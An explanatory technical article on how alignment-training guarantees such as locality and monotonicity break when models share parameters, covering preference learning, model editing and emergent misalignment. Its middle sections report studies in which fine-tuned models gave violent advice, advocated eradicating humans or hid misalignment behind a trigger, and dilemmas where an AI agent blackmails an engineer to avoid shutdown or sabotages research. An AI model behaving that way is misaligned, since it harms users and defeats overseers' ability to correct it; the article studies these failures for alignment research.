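# Which guarantees of alignment methods survive when a model shares parameters across inputs

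## Tables, shared parameters and how guarantees break

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, much of this work is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to fit those judgments. Researchers have proved theorems about such training. Some are about the effect of a single judgment, such as a theorem that reporting a preference for an answer cannot lower that answer's score. Others are about the end result, such as theorems that enough data leads to the right model or that a deletion procedure removes every trace of an example. A developer who could rely on these theorems would know something about a model without testing every case.

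Many of the proofs assume a learner that keeps a separate number for each item it judges. Such a per-item learner is also called tabular, because its numbers could be stored in the rows of a table. A neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, help determine the outputs for many items, so a change made for one input also affects the outputs for others. Practitioners know this problem from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists among the field's practical pitfalls the assumption that convergence results for tabular learners carry over to neural networks.

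### Learning from comparisons

The usual raw material is a comparison. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks the better one. Call the preferred response $a$ and the other $b$. To turn such choices into numbers, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which every response has a score $r$ and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

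$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, a lead of three points about 95%. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these chances, so comparisons can never fix the absolute level of the scores. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss over the dataset:

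$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\sum_{(x,a,b)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big).$$

A reward model is a model trained with this loss to give each response a score. Developers typically build one from a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes attaching a small linear layer that converts the network's final hidden state, a list of numbers computed from the text, into a single score.

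In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then guides a second round of training. The language model now plays the part of a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

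The first term rewards high scores. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the language model before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. If the policy may be any distribution at all, the best one has a closed form: $\pi(y \mid x)$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ divided by a normalizing sum over all possible responses. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model. It is the same for $a$ and $b$, however, and cancels once the formula is solved for $r$ and one score subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

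$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\sum_{(x,a,b)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}\right).$$

The phrase "any distribution at all" describes a table, and the claim that DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy depends on it.

### Why nobody keeps the table

Let an item be a prompt together with one response. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) use one notation for the main ways of scoring items. In a table, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is its own parameter, $\theta_{x,y}$. In a linear model, each item has a fixed list of features $\varphi(x,y)$, and its score is the weighted sum $\theta \cdot \varphi(x,y)$, with the same weights $\theta$ for all items. A neural network computes the features from parameters that training changes along with the weights.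 A table is a linear model in which each item has its own feature, and it differs from other linear models only in that its items share no features.

A table can express any preference, but it would have to be impractically large. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, as 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its pretraining data as more than 15 trillion tokens. There are about $2 \times 10^{15}$ possible sequences of three tokens, over a hundred times the number of tokens in that data. For responses of ten tokens, about the length of a short sentence, there are around $10^{51}$ possibilities, and each prompt would need its own set of rows.

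A table's inability to generalize is a bigger problem than its storage requirements. Almost every row would appear in no comparison and so keep its initial value. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out that feedback covers only a sparse set of comparisons, from which a model must generalize to new responses, new prompts and people who never took part. If annotators praise a polite refusal, a table doesn't raise the value of a reworded version.

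### The coupling formula

How much does training on one item move another? Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ gives item $x$ the output $f(x)$, a single number, and training penalizes that output with a loss $\ell(f(x))$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. By the chain rule,

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \ell'(f(x))\, \nabla f(x),$$

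where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and $\nabla f(x)$, the gradient, lists how sensitive the output is to each parameter. For a small step, the output at another item $x'$ changes by approximately its own gradient times the change in the parameters. Substituting one into the other gives

$$f_{\mathrm{new}}(x') - f(x') \;\approx\; -\,\eta\; \ell'(f(x))\; \big\langle \nabla f(x'),\, \nabla f(x) \big\rangle.$$

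The inner product at the end is the coupling between $x$ and $x'$. The two outputs move in the same direction if it is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative. The neglected terms shrink with the square of the step size. For a linear model they are zero, so the formula is exact.

In a table, each input has its own parameter. The gradient of $f(x)$ therefore has a single nonzero entry, and its inner product with the gradient of $f(x')$ is zero unless $x = x'$. Proofs about per-item learners rely heavily on this fact.

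Suppose the scores of two items both start at 0, and we train the first towards a target of 1 with the squared loss $\tfrac12 (f(x)-1)^2$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $f(x)$ is $0 - 1 = -1$. With a step size of 0.1, a table moves $f(x)$ to 0.1 and leaves $f(x')$ at 0. A linear model behaves differently if the items have overlapping features, such as $\varphi(x) = (1, 0)$ and $\varphi(x') = (0.8, 0.6)$. Its weights move from $(0,0)$ to $(0.1, 0)$, which raises the first score to 0.1 but also raises the second to 0.08, even though the second item is not in the training data. This change is the negative step size times the derivative times the inner product of the features, or $-0.1 \times (-1) \times 0.8$. If the second item's features were $(-0.6, 0.8)$, its score would drop to $-0.06$.

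Comparisons behave a little differently because the loss depends on the gap between two scores. Suppose the same two items are responses to one prompt, with $x$ preferred. When their scores are equal, the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the gap is $-0.5$. One step on the table moves the scores to 0.05 and $-0.05$, a gap of 0.1. With the overlapping features, the same step moves them to 0.01 and $-0.01$, a gap of 0.02. Because the responses share most of their features, raising one score tends to raise the other, so it takes more training to separate their scores.

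The rise to 0.08 in the first example is welcome if $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$, because such generalization is the reason for using shared parameters. If $x'$ is an unrelated question, the same inner product produces interference.

In real networks, coupling is often stronger between inputs that resemble each other. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives a version of the formula for classifiers and tests it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After one deliberately large step on an image of a 4, the network also gave the label "4" more probability on an image of a 9, while its predictions for a 0 hardly changed. Coupling changes during training because the gradients change with the parameters. In Ren's experiment, the couplings were somewhat chaotic for about the first 30 of 1,000 passes through the data. After that, their strengths kept changing,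 but the ranking of which digits affect which stayed fairly stable. Coupling seems to be more stable when a language model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further after its initial training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the matrix of gradient products kept nearly its original direction throughout fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Couplings measured before fine-tuning should therefore remain informative during it, at least for similar runs. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the same kind of analysis to suggest why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases it learned for another.

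Even in a table, the responses' probabilities are not independent, because they must sum to one. If a table stores a score for each response and converts the scores into probabilities, raising one response's score leaves the other scores unchanged but lowers every other response's probability. Updates are therefore "per-item" only in the parameters, and a guarantee about scores may not hold for probabilities.

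### Three ways a proof can fail

The first way a guarantee can break is through coupling between inputs. A proof that assumes training on $x$ affects only $x$ no longer applies once the inner products between different inputs' features are nonzero. This can happen even when the model can represent the right answer perfectly. For example, the features $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$ are linearly independent, so the weights can be chosen to produce any pair of scores. But their inner product is $0.8$, so each training step on one item also changes the other's score.

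Misspecification is a separate problem, in which no setting of the parameters represents the target exactly. Suppose each item in the example has a single feature, 1 for $x$ and 0.8 for $x'$. The scores are then $\theta$ and $0.8\,\theta$, so their ratio is fixed. If the correct scores are 0 and 1, the least-squares fit is $\theta \approx 0.49$, which gives scores of 0.49 and 0.39 and ranks the two items in the wrong order. More data of the same kind will not help, and neither will changing how often each item appears. If $x'$ appears nine times as often as $x$, the fitted scores become 1.07 and 0.85; if $x$ appears nine times as often as $x'$, they become 0.08 and 0.07. A table would return 0 and 1 in every case.

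In general, at the minimum of a table's loss, the derivative with respect to each item's score is zero, which gives one equation per item. Halpern and colleagues prove a theorem about the Bradley–Terry loss by differentiating with respect to one response's score at a time. With shared parameters, there is one equation per parameter, and each is a weighted sum over items, so errors on different items can cancel without each being zero. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) argues that this is normally the case for DPO on language models, because there are far fewer parameters than prompt–response pairs and the true reward typically lies outside the set that the model can express.

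The third way a guarantee can break is path dependence. If a loss has exactly one minimum and training reaches it, the data determine the trained model, and a theorem can compare "the model with this example" to "the model without it". The loss of a neural network has many minima. Which one training approaches, or where it stops short, depends on the random starting point, the order of the data and other incidental details, so each of those phrases could refer to many different models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that models that go through the same training stages in a different order end with different internal states and behavior.

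The differences between seeds are large enough to matter for safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters got a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of a 35-billion-parameter model, changing the seed moved the results more than any change to the data or the training recipe did. The study estimates that confirming the largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The model reasoned in the same language across all three seeds, however. It also routes each input through only some of its parts, which may amplify the differences between seeds.

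Larger models may be less sensitive to the random seed in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predictions of language models trained from different seeds differ. The larger models' predictions diverged and then converged again late in training, while those of the smaller models never reconverged. Models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. These results concern next-word predictions averaged over text, so they do not settle how much two fine-tuned models will differ on a particular harmful request.

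### One step, a local minimum, the best minimum

Theorems with the same wording may describe a single gradient step, a local minimum or the global minimum. A local minimum is a point that no small change of parameters improves, and the theorem describes how it shifts when the data change slightly. The global minimum is the best setting of all. Bareilles and colleagues treat the three cases separately, with different assumptions for each. Their result for a single step needs only a condition on the gradients at the current parameters. Their result for a local minimum also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction there and the new comparison to have only a tiny weight. Their global result assumes a convex, bowl-shaped loss, which is typical of linear models but not of neural networks.

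The mathematics changes as well. If a new example $x$ enters the data with a small weight $\varepsilon$ and training settles at the nearby new minimum, the output at $x'$ changes by about

$$-\,\varepsilon\; \ell'(f(x))\; \nabla f(x')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f(x),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole loss. The coupling formula survives with $H^{-1}$ in the middle, and through $H$ every other training example has a say in the result.

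The difference between one gradient step and the minimum matters even for a table. Suppose annotators have compared response C only with response B, and a new comparison favors A over B. One gradient step on that comparison doesn't change C's score. At the new minimum, however, C's score must keep its old distance from B's. Since B has fallen relative to A, C falls relative to A by the same amount. A proof about tables that relies on zero coupling therefore covers the single step but needs a further argument to cover the minimum.

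Neither may describe the model people end up using. Ren notes that developers often stop training early, when performance on held-out data is good enough. By then the model has been trained for many steps but may not have reached a minimum.

Statistics and voting theory use the word "consistency" differently. In statistics, a method is consistent if its answer converges to the correct one as the data grow without limit. In voting theory, pairwise majority consistency concerns a fixed set of voters. If the majority's preferences between pairs form a ranking, the method must output that ranking. The statistical property assumes that noisy data reveal a correct answer, while the voting property assumes only that people disagree. A method can fail the voting property even when every voter's full ranking is known.

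## Locality: changing one answer without changing others

Locality is the guarantee that training a model to correct one wrong answer leaves its answers to other questions unchanged. A table with a separate row for each question has this guarantee, because a training step changes only one row.

With shared parameters, strict locality requires the coupling, the inner product of two outputs' gradients, to be zero for every pair of distinct items. A model that met this condition throughout training would, like a table, learn nothing about items outside its training data, so strict locality rules out generalization.

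Even a large model cannot make every answer fully independent of the others. In a model with $d$ parameters, each gradient has $d$ entries, so at most $d$ nonzero gradients can be mutually orthogonal. A trillion parameters therefore allow at most a trillion fully independent outputs, but there are roughly $10^{51}$ possible ten-token responses. Far more gradients can be nearly orthogonal, so a network can keep unrelated answers almost independent. The small effects that remain can still add up. If a thousand training examples each move an unrelated score by 0.001 in the same direction, the score moves by 1 in total, and the examples in a fine-tuning set usually have something in common. Developers therefore need some control over which answers change together.

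### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known case of unwanted spillover comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), when the model was given prompts unrelated to programming, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humans. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original experiment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code framed as educational, so the flaws in the code cannot be the whole explanation. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

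Fine-tuning on harmful data from one domain can cause misaligned answers in others even when the data isn't code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on financial and one on sports. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its training domain eight times, giving 1,344 answers per model. The medical model's answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time, the financial model's 34.5% and the sports model's 27.3%.

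Domingues and colleagues compared eight open models on thirteen such datasets. They dropped every test prompt from the domain of the training data, because a model that learns to give bad medical advice and then gives more of it has only learned its task. For twelve of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these hardly changed. They tested eight behaviors, among them deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and expressed each rise in the rate of bad answers as a share of the largest rise possible:

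$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\mathrm{after}} - r_{\mathrm{before}}}{1 - r_{\mathrm{before}}}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5. The average shift across behaviors and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size.

The results at both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may be ordinary mistakes. Qwen's result may be due to the training method, LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added in selected places. In 48 of Qwen's 64 layers, LoRA did not change the parts that carry information between tokens. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run, and different seeds might well reorder the models in the middle of the ranking.

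The averages also hide failures, and finding no misalignment on a few questions is poor evidence of locality. Gemma-4-31B had a mean shift of only 0.079 but a shift of 0.425 on deception, a behavior that was already common before fine-tuning. The models trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues introduced, which much of the later literature uses, although their rate of discriminatory answers had shifted by 0.18.

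Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a pattern in this spillover. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations (the numbers a network computes at its intermediate layers) for each of 822 chat prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. Prompts farther away drew less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. For the models before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The link between distance and harm is roughly what one would expect from the coupling formula, because in a linear layer two items' gradients overlap more when their activations point in similar directions.

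The exact figure warrants caution because it comes from the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers show the same trend. The language model that scored the answers also agreed only moderately with a human (a correlation of 0.60). In three of the four datasets, all but insecure code, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which may itself leave more room for harmful answers.

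Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into a programming exercise. Misalignment rates fell by 52.5% on average. This result counts against one proposed repair, which finds a direction in activation space associated with misalignment and removes it. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned.

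Screening training data for suspicious content doesn't solve the problem either. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

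Models can learn the narrow task alone, but *Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient, which would explain why ordinary training tends to produce it. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update from the same project, describes how the researchers prevented this by adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the kind that RLHF uses, to keep the model's behavior in other domains close to the original. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions. This method requires prompts from the other domains and gives no assurance about domains that those prompts don't represent. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some interventions only hid the misalignment, so that the models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the context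 contained a trigger.

### Spillover that developers want

Alignment training depends on generalization, because nobody can list every situation in which a model might do harm. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to improve generalization in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The main tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

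The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas very similar to the tests, kept transcripts in which it behaved well, and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of them. Misbehavior fell only to 15%. This may be partly because Claude already behaved well in most cases, so filtering changed the data little. Averaged over a model's own samples, the gradient of their log-probability is exactly zero, so training on unfiltered samples doesn't move the model in any consistent direction. Any consistent change has to come from the filtering.

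Improving the answers helped far more. Generating them with instructions that drew out ethical reasoning, then removing those instructions before training, reduced misbehavior to about 3%. Training on 85 million tokens of such data reduced it to about 1%.

Training on 3 million tokens of quite different material lowered the rate of misbehavior on the test dilemmas to the same level as training on near copies of them. In this material, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, never acting as an agent. Training on near copies did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehavior in the audit that compared them. Training on near copies can thus do some harm, because it removes the misbehavior that a test would have detected and leaves much of the underlying problem.

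In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, so the data's distance from the test was not what made it work. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten answers teach reasons as well as conduct, though they say they can't fully explain why their methods work. Their results are also compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because Kutasov and colleagues varied the training data, while Li and colleagues held it fixed and asked which prompts it affected most.

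Less direct training material also helped. In one experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning. In another, Claude improved faster on the dilemmas when ordinary training conversations about harmful requests included descriptions of software tools, even though the tools were of no use for the task.

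Anthropic's more recent assessment is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* itself contains an example. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct was evidently tied to the name.

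On the other side, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers could already name and measure these failures, whereas Lindsey's complaint is about character, which is supposed to hold in situations nobody has thought to test.

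### Editing the weights

A developer who wants to correct one outdated fact wants a much smaller intervention, which model editing tries to provide. Researchers usually judge an edit by three measures, which *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) calls reliability, generality and locality. If the edit concerns the president of Mexico, reliability means that the model names the new president when asked directly, and generality means that it also does so when the question is reworded. Locality means that its answers to unrelated questions match those of the original model. In practice, researchers check locality only on a sample of questions, so it is much weaker than the property of a table, where changing one entry leaves every other entry the same.

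Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, describe a common recipe for editing the weights. A layer multiplies an incoming activation $k$ by a matrix $W$. The editor first searches for an output $v^{\star}$ that would make the model give the new answer, then changes $W$ so that $k$ produces it. The smallest change that does this exactly, and its effect on some other activation $k'$, are

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^{\star} - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k\rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta W\, k' = \frac{k\cdot k'}{\lVert k\rVert^2}\,(v^{\star} - Wk).$$

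The spillover again depends on the inner product. A paraphrase with nearly the same activation receives nearly the whole correction, as it should. An unrelated prompt whose activation has the same length as $k$ and a cosine of 0.1 with it receives a tenth of the correction. A tenth may do no damage, but if 500 corrections each add a tenth in a random direction, the total is a little over twice the size of one full correction.

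Practical editors use more careful formulas, but they still struggle with long sequences of edits. *ForgetBench* (2026) tested four editing methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In preliminary experiments, most combinations became much worse at acquiring new edits and retaining old ones once the sequence was longer than 500 edits.

An edit can leave a layer's output exactly unchanged for a chosen set of inputs if the weight change satisfies $\Delta W\,k' = 0$ for every activation $k'$ on a protected list. *LOKI* (2026) is a recent example of this "null-space" family of editors. In a layer with input dimension $d$, a protected set that spans $r$ dimensions leaves only $d - r$ for all edits, and a new fact whose activation lies entirely within the protected span cannot be edited.

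### Storing corrections outside the weights

Another option is to leave the weights alone and keep the corrections in something close to a table. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a list of entries to one layer of a frozen model. Each entry has three parts:

- a key, which is the activation that entered the layer when the model made its mistake;
- a value, which is a vector trained to make the rest of the network produce the right answer;
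- a radius.

For each new input, GRACE finds the key nearest to the input's activation. If the activation lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer's output is unchanged.

This restores a guarantee of locality, because any input outside every radius gets exactly the original model's output, however many corrections the list contains. The proof is the same as for a table, with regions of activation space in place of rows.

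Which inputs the edit affects then depends on the radius and on how distance is measured. A larger radius covers more rewordings of the edited question but also more unrelated questions, and sometimes no radius separates the two. For example, "Who was president of Mexico in 2010?" may well lie closer to the key for the current president than a roundabout rewording of the original question does, so any radius that covers the rewording also covers the wrong question. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) lists an initial radius of 1 with cosine distance among its settings for GRACE. By the usual definition of cosine distance, that radius covers every activation at less than a right angle to the key.

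Corrections can also interfere with each other. When a new correction falls near an old key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old key's radius and stores no new key. When the answers differ, it shrinks that radius to half the distance between the old key and the new correction. An earlier correction that relied on the old key can then fall outside its radius.

In the original experiments, Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model. The model then scored 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions, while its score on its original test fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Since nothing changes outside the radii, some of the original test questions must have fallen inside one. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.82 on the corrections and lowered the original test score to 0.56. They also tested GPT-2 XL with 1,392 corrections to made-up biographies. Its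 perplexity on ordinary web text, where lower is better, stayed at about 16 with GRACE but rose to 30 with the weight editor ROME and to 1,449 with fine-tuning.

Memory growth depends on how much the corrections have in common. The 1,000 question-answering corrections needed only 137 keys, because many shared an answer and lay close together. The 1,392 biography corrections needed 1,341 keys, nearly one each, as a lookup table would.

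Later systems store more complicated things than single vectors but still need a rule for when to use them. MEMOIR writes each edit into its own subset of extra parameters and activates that subset only if a new prompt matches a stored one. Separate storage alone did not make the edits local. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that performance on irrelevant prompts fell below 0.7 when the matching was disabled, while the full system kept it intact.

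Many of these memories handle rewordings poorly. *User as Engram* (2026) tests recall of personal facts, such as a user's favorite spice. Systems that retrieve stored text did best when the query repeated the stored wording, but got only 60–75% right on paraphrases. The paper also studies a memory indexed by the last few tokens of the text, in which a fact stored once carries over only to phrasings that end in the same tokens. To cover other phrasings, developers have to anticipate them and add a row for each by hand, which raised accuracy to 96.9% on a small test of 16 facts with four rewordings each.

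Cai and colleagues take the idea further in language models that have such a memory built in. Different facts often share entries there (every question ending in "of Alex" uses the same one), so coupling returns. EngramEdit has the model write several phrasings of each fact, then solves for all the changes to the memory together, with a heavier penalty on entries that many inputs use. Let $u_j$ be the change to entry $j$ and $p_j$ the share of unrelated inputs that use it. If each input adds up at most $N$ entries, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

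$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{j\ \mathrm{in\ use}} u_j \Big\rVert^2 \;\le\; N \sum_j p_j\, \lVert u_j\rVert^2 .$$

Cai and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. It limits the average change in what the memory contributes, which is a weaker form of locality because an individual answer may still flip. Their results on CounterFact, a standard set of edits that replace true facts with false ones, show the trade-offs of the different approaches.

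| Method | Edited prompts (%) | Unseen paraphrases (%) | Unrelated facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| MoEEdit, a weight editor | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning the memory at the subject's name | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Simple memory training protects unrelated facts but fails on two in five paraphrases. EngramEdit protects unrelated facts and also works on paraphrases, but it requires a model with the right kind of memory and someone to generate the phrasings. On a second dataset, ZsRE, it scored 93.7% on paraphrases, while accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 41.6% to 38.3%.

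Related facts are harder to update than paraphrases. If Alex moves from Lab M to Lab N, the answer to "In which city does Alex work?" may have to change too. With GRACE, that question probably falls outside the radius and gets the old answer. If it falls inside, the stored value pushes the model towards answering "Lab N" instead of a city. Weight edits don't reliably update related answers either. On MQuAKE, a set of questions that require combining several facts, EngramEdit had nearly three times the accuracy of the strongest competing method when the model wrote out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning probably helps because the model can first state the new employer and then work out the city using knowledge the edit didn't change.

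## Monotonicity: whether a preferred answer's score must rise

Monotonicity is a weaker guarantee than locality. Training on the report "response $a$ is better than response $b$" may change other answers, as long as it moves these two in the right direction. There are several ways to make this precise:

- Under pairwise monotonicity, the gap (the score of $a$ minus the score of $b$) never shrinks.
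- Under individual monotonicity, the score of $a$ never falls and the score of $b$ never rises.
- Under full pairwise monotonicity, $a$ never loses ground to any other response to the same prompt.

Full pairwise monotonicity matters for models that turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each response's probability proportional to the exponential of its score $s$. The probability of $a$ is then

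$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{w\neq a} e^{-(s_a-s_w)}},$$

so it cannot fall if $a$ keeps or improves its position against every other response. A table fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss and a suitable prior has all three properties. With shared parameters, only pairwise monotonicity survives in general, and even that needs conditions.

### Why a table is monotone

Annotators can often say which of two responses is better and by how much. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) extends the Bradley–Terry model to such judgments. Tournesol, a platform on which volunteers compare videos, uses a model of this kind.

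The model starts from a root law $p_0$, the distribution of margins $m$ that annotators would report for two equally good items. A positive margin favors $a$. If the scores of $a$ and $b$ differ by $t$, the model multiplies the probability of each margin by $e^{mt}$ and rescales:

$$p(m \mid t) = p_0(m)\, e^{mt-\Phi(t)}, \qquad \Phi(t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{m\sim p_0}\big[e^{mt}\big].$$

The function $\Phi$, called the cumulant-generating function, does the rescaling. Its first derivative $\Phi'(t)$ is the margin the model expects at gap $t$, and its second derivative $\Phi''(t)$ is the variance of the margin, which is always positive. Each root law gives a different model:

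| Root law | Possible margins | $\Phi(t)$ | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | $-1$ or $1$ | $\log\cosh t$ | $\tanh t$ |
| Uniform | between $-1$ and $1$ | $\log(\sinh t/t)$ | $\coth t - 1/t$ |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | any number | $t^2/2$ | $t$ |

The binary root law gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with scores on half the usual scale.

Every item $i$ has its own score $\theta_i$, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Finding the most probable scores means minimizing

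$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{\theta_i^2}{2\sigma^2} + \sum_{(a,b,m)} \Big[\Phi(\theta_a-\theta_b) - m\,(\theta_a-\theta_b)\Big].$$

The first sum comes from the prior. It pulls scores towards zero and ensures that the loss has exactly one minimum. It also fixes the absolute level of the scores, which comparisons alone cannot do.

Suppose an annotator slightly raises the margin in one comparison of $a$ with $b$. Let $v_i$ be the rate at which the best score for item $i$ changes in response. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, and differentiating those equations gives

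$$\frac{v_i}{\sigma^2} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j) = \begin{cases} 1 & i=a\\ -1 & i=b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$ times $\Phi''(\theta_i-\theta_j)$, so it is never negative. The left side is the Hessian of the loss applied to $v$. This Hessian is the sum of a positive diagonal matrix, $I/\sigma^2$, and a graph Laplacian, the standard matrix for flow along the links of a network. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, compare the system to heat diffusion. The comparison pumps heat from $b$ into $a$, the heat spreads between items that annotators have compared, and some leaks out at every item, so $a$ should be the hottest.

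The proof starts by summing the equations for all items, which cancels the Laplacian terms and leaves $\sum_i v_i = 0$. The $v_i$ cannot all be zero, so the largest is positive. For the item with the largest $v_i$, every difference $v_i - v_j$ is at least zero, so the left side of its equation is positive. Only the equation for $a$ has a positive right side, so that item is $a$. By the same reasoning, $b$ has the smallest value, and it is negative.

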